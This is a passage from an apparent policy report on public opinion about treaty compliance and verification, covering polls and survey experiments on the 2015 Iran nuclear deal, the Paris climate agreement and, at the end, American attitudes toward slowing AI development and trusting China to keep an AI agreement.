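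The penalty for cheating was the return of sanctions. Any of the powers could complain of a serious breach, and the UN Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Without one, the old sanctions came back under a mechanism known as snapback. Russia's veto had protected Syria, but under this rule a single American, British or French veto would restore the sanctions on Iran. In the terms of the worked example, the deal's designers had tried to raise both d and e. Snapback had a drawback as a threat, because Iran had warned it would stop complying if sanctions returned.

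### One deal, several majorities

Different pollsters reported that Americans supported the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, opposed it, or had no view. USIP (2015), a compilation by the United States Institute of Peace, gives the wording of many of the questions. The polls below come from ABC News and the Washington Post, YouGov, Pew, CNN with its polling partner ORC, and Quinnipiac University.

| Poll, 2015 | What the question told people | For | Against | No opinion |
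|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post, July | Sanctions lifted, no nuclear weapons, inspectors, sanctions return if Iran cheats | 56 | 37 | 7 |
| YouGov, July | Limits on nuclear activity in return for lifting sanctions | 43 | 30 | 26 |
| Pew, July | Nothing about the terms | 33 | 45 | 22 |
| CNN/ORC, August, half the sample | Some sanctions eased, major restrictions, more inspection, but programme continues | 50 | 46 | 4 |
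| CNN/ORC, August, other half | Congress must approve a deal aimed at preventing Iranian weapons | 41 | 56 | 2 |
| Quinnipiac, August | Nothing about the terms | 25 | 55 | 20 |

Mentioning inspectors and penalties seems to raise support, but these polls also differ in dates, methods and samples. iMediaEthics (2015), a site that monitors the news media, commissioned a cleaner test in August. Interviewers asked a random half of 1,000 adults whether Congress should support or oppose the agreement, or whether they were unsure. Seventeen percent supported it, 24 percent opposed it and 57 percent were unsure. The other half heard the ABC/Post description, and 44 percent supported the deal while 40 percent opposed it.

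The description raised support by 27 points and opposition by 16, a net gain of 11 points for the deal. Even that gain may not be due to the inspectors, because the first question offered "unsure" as an answer and the second didn't, and the description also told people that the deal aimed to stop Iran getting nuclear weapons. Only 25 percent of the half who heard no description knew this was the aim, and another 11 percent thought the deal authorised Iran to make a limited number of them.

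The new supporters were also lukewarm. Among respondents who heard the description, only half of the supporters would have been upset if Congress had rejected the deal, while 85 percent of the opponents would have been upset if Congress had backed it. Opponents were therefore more likely to contact their senators, which the 44 to 40 result didn't show.

When people lacked facts about the deal, they relied partly on party identity. HuffPost's *Contradictory Iran Polls Show Why It Matters How You Ask* reported that Republicans were 41 points more likely than Democrats to disapprove in Pew's poll, which did not describe the deal, and 29 points more likely to oppose it in the ABC/Post poll, which did.

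### Doubters who supported it anyway

People who doubted that the deal would keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons were more likely to oppose it, but a large minority of them supported it. According to ABC's analysis of its July poll, reprinted in Iran as Financial Tribune's *US Public Favors Nuclear Agreement*, 35 percent of people were at least somewhat confident that the deal would work, and 86 percent of them supported it. Of the 64 percent who were less confident, 40 percent supported it. Because this group was so much larger, it made up nearly half of the deal's supporters.

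Party explains part of both confidence in the deal and support for it. Fifty-six percent of Democrats were confident in the deal and 69 percent supported it, compared with 21 and 41 percent of Republicans. If confident people in both parties had supported the deal at the overall rate of 86 percent, and doubters at 40 percent, about 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans would have supported it, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was 28 points. Differences in confidence can therefore account for at most a little over half of the party gap, and possibly less, since some Republicans probably doubted the deal because they already disliked it or the president who made it. We can't tell from the polls which came first.

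Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015) reports doubt about Iran separately from doubt about monitoring. Among people who had heard of the deal, 26 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence that Iran's leaders would keep their side, and 45 percent had that much confidence that the United States and international agencies could monitor them. Among those who approved of the deal, 48 percent had little or no confidence in Iran, but 75 percent had confidence in the monitors. At least 23 percent of supporters therefore trusted the monitors without trusting Iran, the attitude Reagan had recommended towards Moscow. Pew's figures imply that about a quarter of the people who doubted Iran approved of the deal, as did slightly under a fifth of those who doubted the monitors.

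Confidence in the monitors split along party lines, which makes it harder to win people over with inspections. Sixty-nine percent of Democrats were confident, compared with 22 percent of Republicans, a gap about as wide as the one over the deal itself. The question also covered monitoring by the United States, so some Republicans may have doubted that the Obama administration would report any violations it found.

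By early September, public approval of the deal had dropped from 33 to 21 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015). Confidence in Iran had slipped only from 25 to 20 percent, and confidence in the monitors from 46 to 42 percent, so growing fear of cheating can't explain much of the fall. Most of the lost supporters seem to have stopped having an opinion. The share of people who had heard nothing about the deal rose from 21 to 30 percent during a fierce debate in Washington, while Democrats who had heard a lot about it approved as strongly as before.

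In a CNN/ORC poll that month, 60 percent still thought Iran was extremely or very likely to violate the deal, and another 30 percent thought it somewhat likely. Since 47 percent wanted Congress to approve the deal, at least 37 percent of Americans wanted a deal that they thought Iran was at least somewhat likely to break. Sixty-four percent also favoured military action if Iran cheated. *Americans Favor Deal with Iran; Willing to Back with Force* (Smeltz and Kafura, 2015) reports that nearly six in ten backed air strikes in that event. After Syria, such hypothetical answers should be treated as weak evidence of whether the public would support force in practice.

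### What a full briefing changed

In August 2015 CISSM had 702 registered voters read a summary of the deal's terms, including the 24-day limit and the return of sanctions. The voters then rated criticisms of the deal, replies to those criticisms, and arguments for and against three alternatives. Congressional staff and other experts had checked the material for balance.

Seventy-nine percent of respondents, including 71 percent of Democrats, found it convincing that Iran could use the 24 days to hide illegal work. No other argument convinced as many people. Fifty-three percent were convinced by the reply that satellites would watch the site and nuclear traces would remain. The deal's verification was unusually thorough, but the deal was still most vulnerable to the complaint that inspections weren't thorough enough. The standard of "anytime, anywhere" inspections is easy to understand, and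 any real agreement will fall short of it.

The voters still leaned towards approval. At first, 52 percent recommended the deal and 47 percent did not. The opponents then had to choose an alternative or change their minds, and enough switched to raise approval to 55 percent. Most voters had doubted the alternatives. Seventy-nine percent thought Iran was unlikely to return to the table and make more concessions, and 81 percent thought military threats were unlikely to work. Someone could therefore find the criticisms convincing and still vote for the deal.

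Opinion moved very little during the exercise. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating for approving the deal rose from 5.1 to 5.3, and the rating for rejecting it fell from 5.6 to 5.1. Republicans became slightly less hostile to the deal. Participants first rated these options after the briefing on the terms, so the scores measure only the effect of the arguments.

Republican opinion had changed more before the August 2015 survey than during it. In February, before the final terms existed, the Program for Public Consultation (2015) had run a similar survey on whether to make a deal that allowed limited enrichment under intrusive inspections. Sixty-one percent were in favour, including 61 percent of Republicans, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of independents. By August, approval among briefed respondents had fallen to 33 percent for Republicans but risen to 72 percent for Democrats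 and 61 percent for independents. The August questionnaire covered the deal's weak points in much more detail, but if that had caused the drop, it should have put off some Democrats and independents too. The more likely cause is that Republicans had learned by then where their party stood. The drop also fits the theory that a president with a dovish reputation gets less credit for a deal with a rival.

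David Moore, who directed the iMediaEthics poll, objected to this kind of research, arguing that people who have been briefed no longer represent the public. He is right if the aim is to predict how voters will react, since almost none of them will read such a briefing. But CISSM's method shows that a majority could still support the deal after reading detailed criticism of the inspections, which a one-sentence poll can't show.

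### Messages about trust

Kwong (2024), in *Messaging and the Bomb*, published in The Nonproliferation Review, tested shorter arguments in an experiment. In January 2022, while diplomats were trying to revive the deal, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans in four groups. Everyone read a short description of the deal and said whether they supported it, opposed it or didn't know. Each group then read one argument for the deal and one against it, both on a single theme: the terms of the agreement, its effect on alliances, its effect on American security, or trust. The trust arguments covered both Iran's reliability and the IAEA's checks. People then gave their opinion again. The arguments weren't attributed to politicians, so the results don't include the effect of party loyalty to a messenger.

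Support for the deal fell in every group, by an average of seven points. Opposition rose by three points and "don't know" by four. The differences between the four themes were small enough to be chance. Among the people who read about trust, support fell by a net seven points. In that group, 29 percent of the initial supporters stopped supporting the deal, mostly switching to "don't know". Only 16 percent of the initial opponents changed their answer, but 10 percent of the initial opponents switched to supporting the deal, the highest rate in any group. Kwong takes this as a sign that arguments about verification have some strength. This evidence is weak, since each group had about 250 members and 10 percent of its opponents can't have been more than a dozen people.

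People did the same exercise for AUKUS, the plan for the United States and Britain to help Australia get nuclear-powered submarines. Only the arguments about alliances, not those about Australia's trustworthiness, had a measurable effect.

The two Iran studies seem to disagree, since hearing arguments from both sides slightly increased support for the deal in 2015 and reduced it in 2022. By 2022 the United States had left the deal and Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the old limits, which may be enough to explain the difference. People in the two studies also made different comparisons. CISSM's voters had to weigh the deal against sanctions, new talks and threats of war, while Kwong's respondents read one argument on each side and could answer "don't know". Doubt about Iran hurts a deal more when people aren't thinking about what happens without one, which is perhaps why opponents of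 agreements prefer to discuss the agreement rather than the alternatives. Even so, more people in each of Kwong's groups supported the deal than opposed it at the end.

### Clean reports and a belief in cheating

President Obama never sent the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed the approval of two thirds of senators. Under a law passed in spring 2015, Congress could block the deal, but opponents needed two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. They fell short that September, when the public was evenly split at best. Because the deal was not a treaty, a later president could also leave it without asking the Senate.

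Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. CNN (2018) had just found that 63 percent of Americans wanted to stay in and 29 percent wanted to leave. In the same poll, 62 percent said Iran had violated the terms and 19 percent said it had not. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have wanted to stay in a deal they believed Iran had violated.

By 2018, the IAEA had been reporting for more than two years that Iran was complying with the deal. Iran had slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, a reactor material, twice in 2016 and corrected it, but inspectors had found nothing like the cheating that critics had predicted. In 2015, 60 percent of poll respondents had called a violation extremely or very likely, and in 2018, 62 percent thought one had happened. The poll questions were different, but the results show no clear sign that the inspectors' findings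 reduced public doubt.

Many of the people CNN polled had presumably read neither the inspectors' reports nor the deal's terms, and answered from their opinion of Iran. CNN's question didn't mention inspectors. USIP's *Poll* (2018) gathers other surveys from the same weeks, and in one by CBS, 57 percent said they didn't know enough to say whether the United States should stay in the deal. Pew found that 26 percent had heard nothing about it. Trump had spent years attacking the deal, and 80 percent of those who approved of his presidency thought Iran had violated it. Two days before CNN's interviews began, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had presented stolen Iranian documents about past weapons work on television. Viewers could easily have missed that the programme described in them had mostly ended by 2003.

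The 63 percent majority for staying in the deal was softer than it looks. When CBS let people say they didn't know enough, the rest split evenly, 21 percent to 21 percent. Pew found that 32 percent approved of the deal and 40 percent disapproved. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Wire, 42 percent wanted to remain and 29 percent wanted to leave. After the withdrawal, the gap between Trump's and Hillary Clinton's voters widened when pollsters reminded them of Trump's decision, according to a HuffPost analysis reprinted in Iran Times (2018). On Graham's scale, 63 percent is a consensus, but Trump withdrew anyway, and 51 percent of Republicans in CNN's poll favored leaving.

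### What inspection could not settle

One of Trump's reasons for leaving the deal was that the IAEA had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also objected that the limits would expire, that the deal ignored Iran's missiles, and that sanctions relief had paid for its allies' wars. Voters CISSM surveyed in 2015 had found several of these points convincing. Better inspections could have addressed only the objection about access to military sites. A 2017 report that Iran was complying could do little to reassure people who worried about what it would do in 2030.

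The deal's verification also did not address the possibility that the United States would leave. In August 2015 about two thirds of Iranians thought it at least somewhat likely that Washington would lift sanctions as required. By April 2018 almost none had any confidence that the United States would keep its side, according to a survey that USIP summarised, and 67 percent wanted Iran to retaliate if it withdrew. People in Iran may be guarded with pollsters, but their doubt proved justified. The American exit was public, so nobody needed to detect it. But the snapback of sanctions could punish only Iran, and European governments could not make up for the lost trade, so Iran's main remedy was to stop complying.

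Iran waited a year after the United States left the deal, then exceeded the limits step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade, and had cut back inspectors' access. The timing suggests that Iran had not wanted this all along, or at least that it was willing to wait while it benefited from the deal, though a cynic could still read the breaches as showing its original intent. Either way, the monitoring depended on the deal, so the world began to know less about the programme just as it became more dangerous.

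American support for a nuclear deal was about the same in spring 2025, when the United States and Iran held direct talks, as the Chicago Council had measured ten years earlier, before the deal existed. *Six in 10 Americans Support US Participation in a Nuclear Agreement* (El Baz and Smeltz) found majorities of Democrats and independents in favour, but only a minority of Republicans. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

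Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and the UN sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. The mechanism worked as designed, seven years after the United States left the deal. Five months after the sanctions returned, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

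## Climate accords: experiments on enforcement and on other countries' failures

The Iran deal had automatic penalties for cheating, but most Americans expected cheating anyway. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target for cutting greenhouse gases and has no formal penalties. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* explains that the agreement relies on publicity to embarrass countries that miss their targets, and describes a study that concluded this can work on many of them.

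Political scientists have studied public opinion on climate agreements in large survey experiments that randomly varied treaty terms and news about other countries. This let them isolate the effect of each factor, which the polls on SALT II and Iran could not do. Most of these experiments measured support. Few asked whether people expected other countries to comply, and none of those described here varied the chance that a cheating country would be caught.

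### What people want in a climate treaty

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) reports a conjoint experiment in which YouGov showed 8,500 adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate agreements in summer 2012. Six features of the agreements varied at random: the monthly cost to an average household, how countries shared the costs, how many joined, what share of world emissions they produced, who monitored them, and the penalty for missing a target. Each person saw four pairs, chose one agreement from each, and rated every agreement from 1 to 10 by how likely they were to vote for it in a referendum.

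| Change in the agreement | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP ($53 to $107 a month for a US household) | −10 points |
| 80 countries join, up from 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries join, up from 20 | +15 points |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, when otherwise only rich ones would pay | +5 to +7 points |
| Medium penalty instead of none | −2 points |
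| High penalty instead of none | −5 points |

Cost had the largest effect on support, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the amount. Wide participation could offset much of it. Increasing the number of countries from 20 to 160 raised support by more than the amount lost when the monthly cost doubled from $53. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013), a Stanford press release about the version published in 2013, reports a 15-point gain from having 80 countries take part. The 2012 paper reports that gain for 160 countries, so the release may have confused the two.

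People may have cared how many countries joined because they thought a wider agreement would do more for the climate, or because they disliked paying when others didn't. Bechtel and Scheve found signs of both. Having 160 countries in the agreement added 20 points among people who already favoured international action on climate, compared with 9 among everyone else. That fits the first explanation, because people who want emissions to fall should care most about whether a treaty works.

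To test the second, the survey included a game in which two respondents would each win a gift card and could give part of it to the other, with the gift doubling in value. Respondents said how much they would give if the other winner gave nothing, a quarter, half and so on. Some people, known as conditional cooperators, would give more if the other winner gave more. They were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in a climate agreement as people whose gifts depended less on what the other winner did.

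### Penalties and monitors

A small penalty for missing targets raised support for an agreement in France and Germany but made no clear difference in Britain or the United States. It appealed only to people who already favoured climate cooperation, raising their support by about 4 points. Larger penalties reduced support in all four countries.

The experiment expressed each penalty as a monthly charge on an average household in the respondent's own country ($11, $32 or $43 in the United States). Respondents were therefore saying how large a fine they would risk paying themselves if their government missed its target, so the results don't show that the public wants cheats treated gently. A voter who dislikes the $43 fine may be happy to see China pay one. Americans faced no such dilemma over the snapback of sanctions on Iran, which could only hurt Iran.

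In a later experiment that gave no cost for the penalties, Chinese and American respondents both preferred climate agreements with stronger legal status and enforcement, which supports this reading.

People in all four countries preferred an independent commission to letting each government monitor itself. But putting the United Nations or Greenpeace in charge reduced support among people who were lukewarm about climate cooperation. Bechtel and Scheve suspect that these people thought such monitors would push for deeper cuts. The people a treaty most needs to win over are the most likely to think its monitors are biased against them. The Iran deal had the same problem, as most Republicans had little confidence in the monitors.

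Two more recent experiments studied public preferences about climate transfers, the money that rich countries give poorer ones for climate projects. Researchers surveyed 2,006 Americans in August 2022 and 1,459 Indians over the following winter, using conjoint designs that matched as closely as possible. Indians preferred transfers with some monitoring to transfers with none, and their favourite was joint monitoring by the Indian government and the donor's. This is encouraging, because people often assume that poorer countries will see foreign monitors as an insult. However, the Indian respondents were online, and were wealthier and better educated than most Indians. The American experiment didn't vary monitoring, so the common view that both publics want it depends on other evidence about donor countries.

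Americans in that study did respond strongly to what other rich countries were doing. Their support rose by 5 points if half of those countries had similar programmes and by 11 points if 90 percent did. Indians were also more supportive of transfers that a larger number of developing countries had accepted.

### How far good design can take a treaty

According to Jordan, moving from an unpopular agreement design to a popular one raised American support from 29 to 47 percent and turned majority opposition into majority support in the other three countries. Much of the gain comes from lower cost. In a similar comparison in the 2012 paper, the popular agreement cost an American household $53 a month and the unpopular one $213. Negotiators usually can't cut a real treaty's cost by three quarters without also reducing what it does.

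As with SALT II, more people supported cooperation in general than supported a particular agreement, a gap that hurt that treaty. Before the experiment, 51 percent of Americans said they supported international cooperation to cut emissions "even if this involves significant costs". When they saw specific terms and their costs, only 32 percent gave a rating of 6 or more. In Germany the figures were 73 and 40 percent.

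### Telling people that other countries burn more coal

The Paris Agreement replaced the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets with voluntary national ones, so governments can miss them without breaking a legal obligation. If voters insisted on reciprocity, news of one country's failure would turn people elsewhere against the agreement. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) tested this on 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States.

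Each person chose between two climate agreements five times. The agreements differed in household cost, the number of countries, which big emitters took part, and legal strength, up to a binding treaty with sanctions, among other features. Researchers also randomly assigned respondents to six groups. One group saw no extra information, and another saw figures on their own country's coal consumption. The other four saw those figures next to figures for China (for Americans) or the United States (for Chinese respondents), for Britain, for unnamed "other countries" whose consumption was rising, or for unnamed "other countries" whose consumption was falling.

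The news about coal reduced support for the agreements only slightly. The largest drop in support for the most popular agreement, about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, came after people read that Britain was burning more coal. Even then, the probability that people would choose that agreement stayed above 0.75. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to other countries' coal use.

Americans reacted mostly by wanting a tighter deal. Those who learned that China was burning more coal became keener on including China and on giving the agreement a formal legal basis. High household costs also put Americans off less when other countries' emissions were rising than when those emissions were falling, as if Americans felt they had to make up the difference. Americans who saw only their own country's coal figures also moved towards binding agreements, so Chinese behaviour can't be the whole reason for that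 shift.

These results are reassuring for the Paris Agreement, but they prove less than the title suggests.

The main difficulty, a common one in conjoint experiments, is that people had to pick one agreement from each pair. If the news about coal had made someone dislike every climate agreement equally, that person would still have chosen the better of the two each time, and the results would have been the same. So the experiment shows that the news barely changed which agreements people preferred, but not whether it made them less willing to have an agreement at all. Bechtel and Scheve's referendum ratings avoid this problem, but their study didn't test the effect of bad news about other countries.

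Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer acknowledge that the choice of coal is another limit. Burning less coal cleans the local air, so people may want their country to do it whatever other countries do. They argue that this did not drive the results, because the Chinese and American publics answered in broadly similar ways even though air pollution from coal is far worse in China. The experiment also described rising coal use rather than a country violating an agreement it had signed, which is what people fear in arms control.

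The Chinese results need particular caution. Most Chinese respondents who saw that their own country's coal consumption had risen failed the survey's comprehension check. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suspect this was because of the political climate in China, though respondents may also have focused on a small dip in 2011–12. Excluding those who failed the check did not significantly change the results. Still, if people are reluctant to acknowledge an awkward fact about China, their other answers may be guarded too.

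### Rewarding effort without punishing failure

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) examines how common conditional cooperation is, beginning with two existing polls that together covered 26 countries. One asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79 percent wanted to do as much as possible. In the other poll, which covered 16 countries, 86 percent wanted action whether or not the rest of the world reached a deal, and 8 percent wanted their country to act only if others did.

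People can easily say "as much as possible" when no price is mentioned. Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected higher energy prices were just as unconditional in their support, but expecting a price rise is milder than reading about a cost of $107 a month.

The American government insisted more on reciprocity than the American public did. In 1997 the Senate resolved that the country should not sign any climate agreement unless developing countries took on commitments too. But in nine surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80 percent of Americans with an opinion wanted to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did, and only 9 percent wanted cuts only if both industrial and developing countries acted too.

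Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels by various amounts. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to +100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries held steady, 64 if they made small cuts, and above 70 if they made large ones. If the others burned more, the average stayed near 53, because some people wanted to retaliate but about as many wanted to compensate by cutting more. The sample came from an online job site and had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern held in both parties.

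So people were willing to match other countries' good behaviour but mostly not their bad behaviour. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022), a follow-up by the pair who ran the coal study, found much the same in China and the United States. News that other countries were cutting emissions raised support for more action at home, while the effect of news about increases abroad depended on which country it was and on the home country's own record.

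If nobody will burn more coal in response to cheating, threatening to do so can't deter it. Tingley and Tomz found that Americans preferred other responses. They asked respondents about a country that had said it would use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Only 3 percent wanted the United States to burn more in return, while 48 percent wanted to criticise the country publicly and 37 percent wanted to cut off trade with it. Among a random half of respondents, who were told that the country had made its promise in a treaty, support was higher, at 59 percent for public criticism and 51 percent for cutting off trade.

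That 14-point rise is the best evidence in this literature that a treaty can make people more willing to enforce a promise. In the worked example, signing a treaty may itself raise e, the chance of an effective response. But as with Syria, people may find punishment less attractive once it is real. A trade embargo on a major partner would cost American households money, which the question did not mention.

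### Does it help if others join in?

A more recent study suggests that other countries' behaviour matters more than Tingley and Tomz thought. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a national carbon tax. If their country introduced the tax alone, 53 percent approved, compared with 59 percent if other major economies did the same.

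The researchers also told some respondents how well the tax would work. Among those who read that it would prevent most of the damage from climate change, having other countries join still added about 5 points. Among those who read that it would prevent only a little, it added almost nothing. People may care whether other countries join only when they think the tax is worthwhile, but this study isn't enough to establish that.

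In a second experiment, which included Americans, Bechtel and colleagues varied the cost of climate policy at home and abroad separately. A very expensive policy at home lost 25 points of support when other countries paid very little and 21 points when they paid a great deal, so reciprocity offset only about a sixth of the effect of cost. Support was highest when everyone paid the same.

These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Most people will support some action without waiting for others, and knowing that others are acting makes somewhat more people willing. In *They reduce, we reduce*, Tam, Ohnuma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, and found that those who thought other countries were doing more tended to support more action at home. A survey like this can't rule out the reverse, that people who favour climate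 action are inclined to think well of other countries' efforts.

### Underestimating other people

If some people cooperate only when others do, it matters that people tend to underestimate others' willingness to cooperate. Eco-Business' *Why the global backing for climate action is ‘underestimated’* reports on a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but respondents systematically underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would. Politicians and officials seem to make the same mistake. Corporate Knights' *There’s much more support for climate action than policymakers think, study finds* describes an Oxford study in which people involved in global environmental policy greatly underestimated the public's willingness to contribute.

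The gap between actual and estimated support is not always large. *Regional variation in social norm nudges* reports a European survey in which 7,191 people rated their support for EU climate goals on a five-point scale and estimated other people's support. For the less ambitious goals, actual support averaged 3.83 and estimated support 3.68. Seventy percent of respondents supported the goals, and 70 percent thought that others did. But 28 percent supported the goals completely, while only 9 percent thought that others did. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, since anyone guessing an average will avoid the top of the scale.

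Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes research that found that telling people the true figure did not automatically lead to more action. The research looked at what people did as well as what they said. One of the researchers blamed the gap between people's estimates and the true figure on their being bad at estimation, not on ignorance or bias.

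Something similar could happen with weapons. Large majorities of both Americans and Russians wanted nuclear limits in 2019, and probably few people in either country knew how the other public felt. But finding out might not reassure them much. An American who expects Russia to cheat is usually thinking of the Kremlin, and may believe that the Kremlin doesn't care what Russians want.

### When a country's own leader walks out

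President Trump announced the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, which let researchers study a different kind of failure, in which the home government leaves. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) summarises experiments by the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate.

Shortly before the inauguration, they showed Americans one of three expert forecasts: that the country would probably leave the agreement, that it would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. People who read that it would probably leave supported the agreement less, especially Republicans. After the announcement, the researchers surveyed some of the same people again and found that Republican support had fallen by 9.3 points. This follow-up had no comparison group, but its result was in the same direction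 as the experiment's.

This drop did not require an accusation that another country was cheating. Republicans seem to have taken the president's decision as a sign that the agreement was less valuable, as they may have done with the INF Treaty in 2019. The withdrawal barely changed their beliefs about climate change itself.

The United States left the Paris agreement although most Americans wanted to stay. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Despite Trump Withdrawal, Americans Back Paris Climate Agreement* describes a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 50 percent of Republicans favoured staying in, and overall support looked unchanged since 2023. Steady overall support is compatible with a 9-point drop among Republicans. If they make up about a third of the public, the drop lowers the national figure by only 3 points, which an ordinary poll could easily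 miss. EPIC's *About half of Americans view climate and energy policy as very important*, from a University of Chicago energy institute, reports that less than a third of Republicans supported the withdrawal and the rollback of environmental rules that came with it.

The American exit did not spread much distrust abroad. Arias and Bassan-Nygate told some people in Argentina about the American decision, and their support for the agreement did not meaningfully change. Support fell when people read that Argentina itself might leave. *Disapproval of Climate Policy Dismantlement* (Kenny 2023) shows that foreigners disapproved of the first American withdrawal, but that does not mean they wanted their own countries to leave too.

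### Would people be as patient about weapons?

The climate experiments suggest that the public can tolerate a fair amount of failure by other countries. Whether that holds for arms control depends mostly on how much harm a country can do by cheating.

A version of the worked example shows this, again with made-up numbers. Suppose a climate agreement brings a voter benefits of 10 if everyone complies, and the burden of the voter's own share of the effort is 4, so the agreement is worth 6. If a country responsible for three tenths of the promised cuts makes none of them, the benefits fall to 7 and the agreement is still worth 3. A voter who is certain that this country will cheat and that nobody will respond should still support the agreement. The arms control voter in the original example had far more to lose from undetected cheating, and so had reason to reject an unmonitored agreement.

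Climate accords differ from arms control because climate damage depends on the world's total emissions, while military strength is relative. If one country hides missiles while the other destroys its own, the cheat may gain a decisive advantage, and the honest side would have been better off with no treaty. Americans' reactions in the experiment about Arctic bases followed this logic.

Past polls on nuclear testing also suggest that people are much less patient about weapons than about pollution. Hardly any of Tingley and Tomz's respondents wanted to answer foreign pollution with more American pollution, but Minnesotans overwhelmingly approved when the United States answered Soviet nuclear tests with its own in 1961. Burning more coal hurts the country that does it, whereas resuming tests seemed to restore a balance. Whether other countries took part also mattered more for weapons. In the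 late 1950s, support for a halt to testing was 36 points higher when the question included Russia, while the equivalent gap for a carbon tax was 6 points. These are old polls with differently worded questions, not an experiment, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Trade policy offers a better-controlled comparison. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports survey experiments in China in which learning about American trade barriers reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. Yet Chinese respondents barely reacted to other countries' coal use, and a separate experiment, *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy?*, found strong Chinese support for climate action without reciprocity. The most likely explanation is that people react more strongly to actions aimed at their own country,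 as tariffs are and coal use is not. Cheating on an arms treaty is much more like a tariff in this respect. Chinese respondents may also find it safer to complain about American trade policy than to say anything about coal.

In the study of climate transfers, Americans and Indians both preferred to deal with allies and democracies, and they cared far more about this than about a partner's economy or its potential to cut emissions. That preference may weaken support for arms control, which usually means an agreement with a rival. But an arms treaty that leaves out the rival is pointless, and Americans who read about China's coal wanted China in the climate agreement.

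Small violations may be the exception. Leaks from underground tests breached the 1963 test ban without causing much controversy. The harm was slight and the treaty was popular, so the situation was close to the climate case. *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation* (Walter, 2026) offers a general account that fits both cases, in which voters weigh the immediate drawbacks of a harsh response against the long-run risk of letting a country get away with non-cooperation, and get tougher as that risk grows.

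Tingley and Tomz suggested in 2013 that researchers study reciprocity in arms control in the same way. In a good test, researchers would tell a random half of the sample about a rival's violation and how large it was, and would let respondents reject every treaty on offer.

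## AI agreements: support for limits and distrust of China

If a company lost control of a powerful AI system, the damage might spread to other countries, as with climate change, so every country gains when any of them is careful. But AI also brings military and commercial advantages, so a country that slowed down while its rival cheated could, as with missiles, end up weaker than if it had signed nothing. Many Americans seem to hold both views. In 2025 and 2026 most of them wanted limits on AI development, and in an earlier poll about three quarters did not trust China's ruling party to comply with an international agreement on limits.

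The United States and China have no AI treaty, so most polls are about domestic rules and a few are about hypothetical agreements. These polls are a good guide to whether people want AI controlled, but they don't reliably predict whether people would support a particular deal with China.

### How many people want to slow down

In late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast".

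Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same week, gave people four options for American AI companies. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

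Alarming news that month may have raised these numbers. A researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported the call. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults taken that September. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26 percent thought AI leaders' warnings of this kind were a marketing stunt, so for most people the warnings worked as elite cues.

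Support for a pause ranges from under half to about two thirds, depending on the question. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. In summer 2025, a year before the alarm, 67 percent of 1,509 adults supported a pause in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Verasight described the pause as temporary, credited the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks. In the Politico poll, 40 percent of Trump voters and 28 percent of Harris voters agreed with the opposite view, that companies should keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

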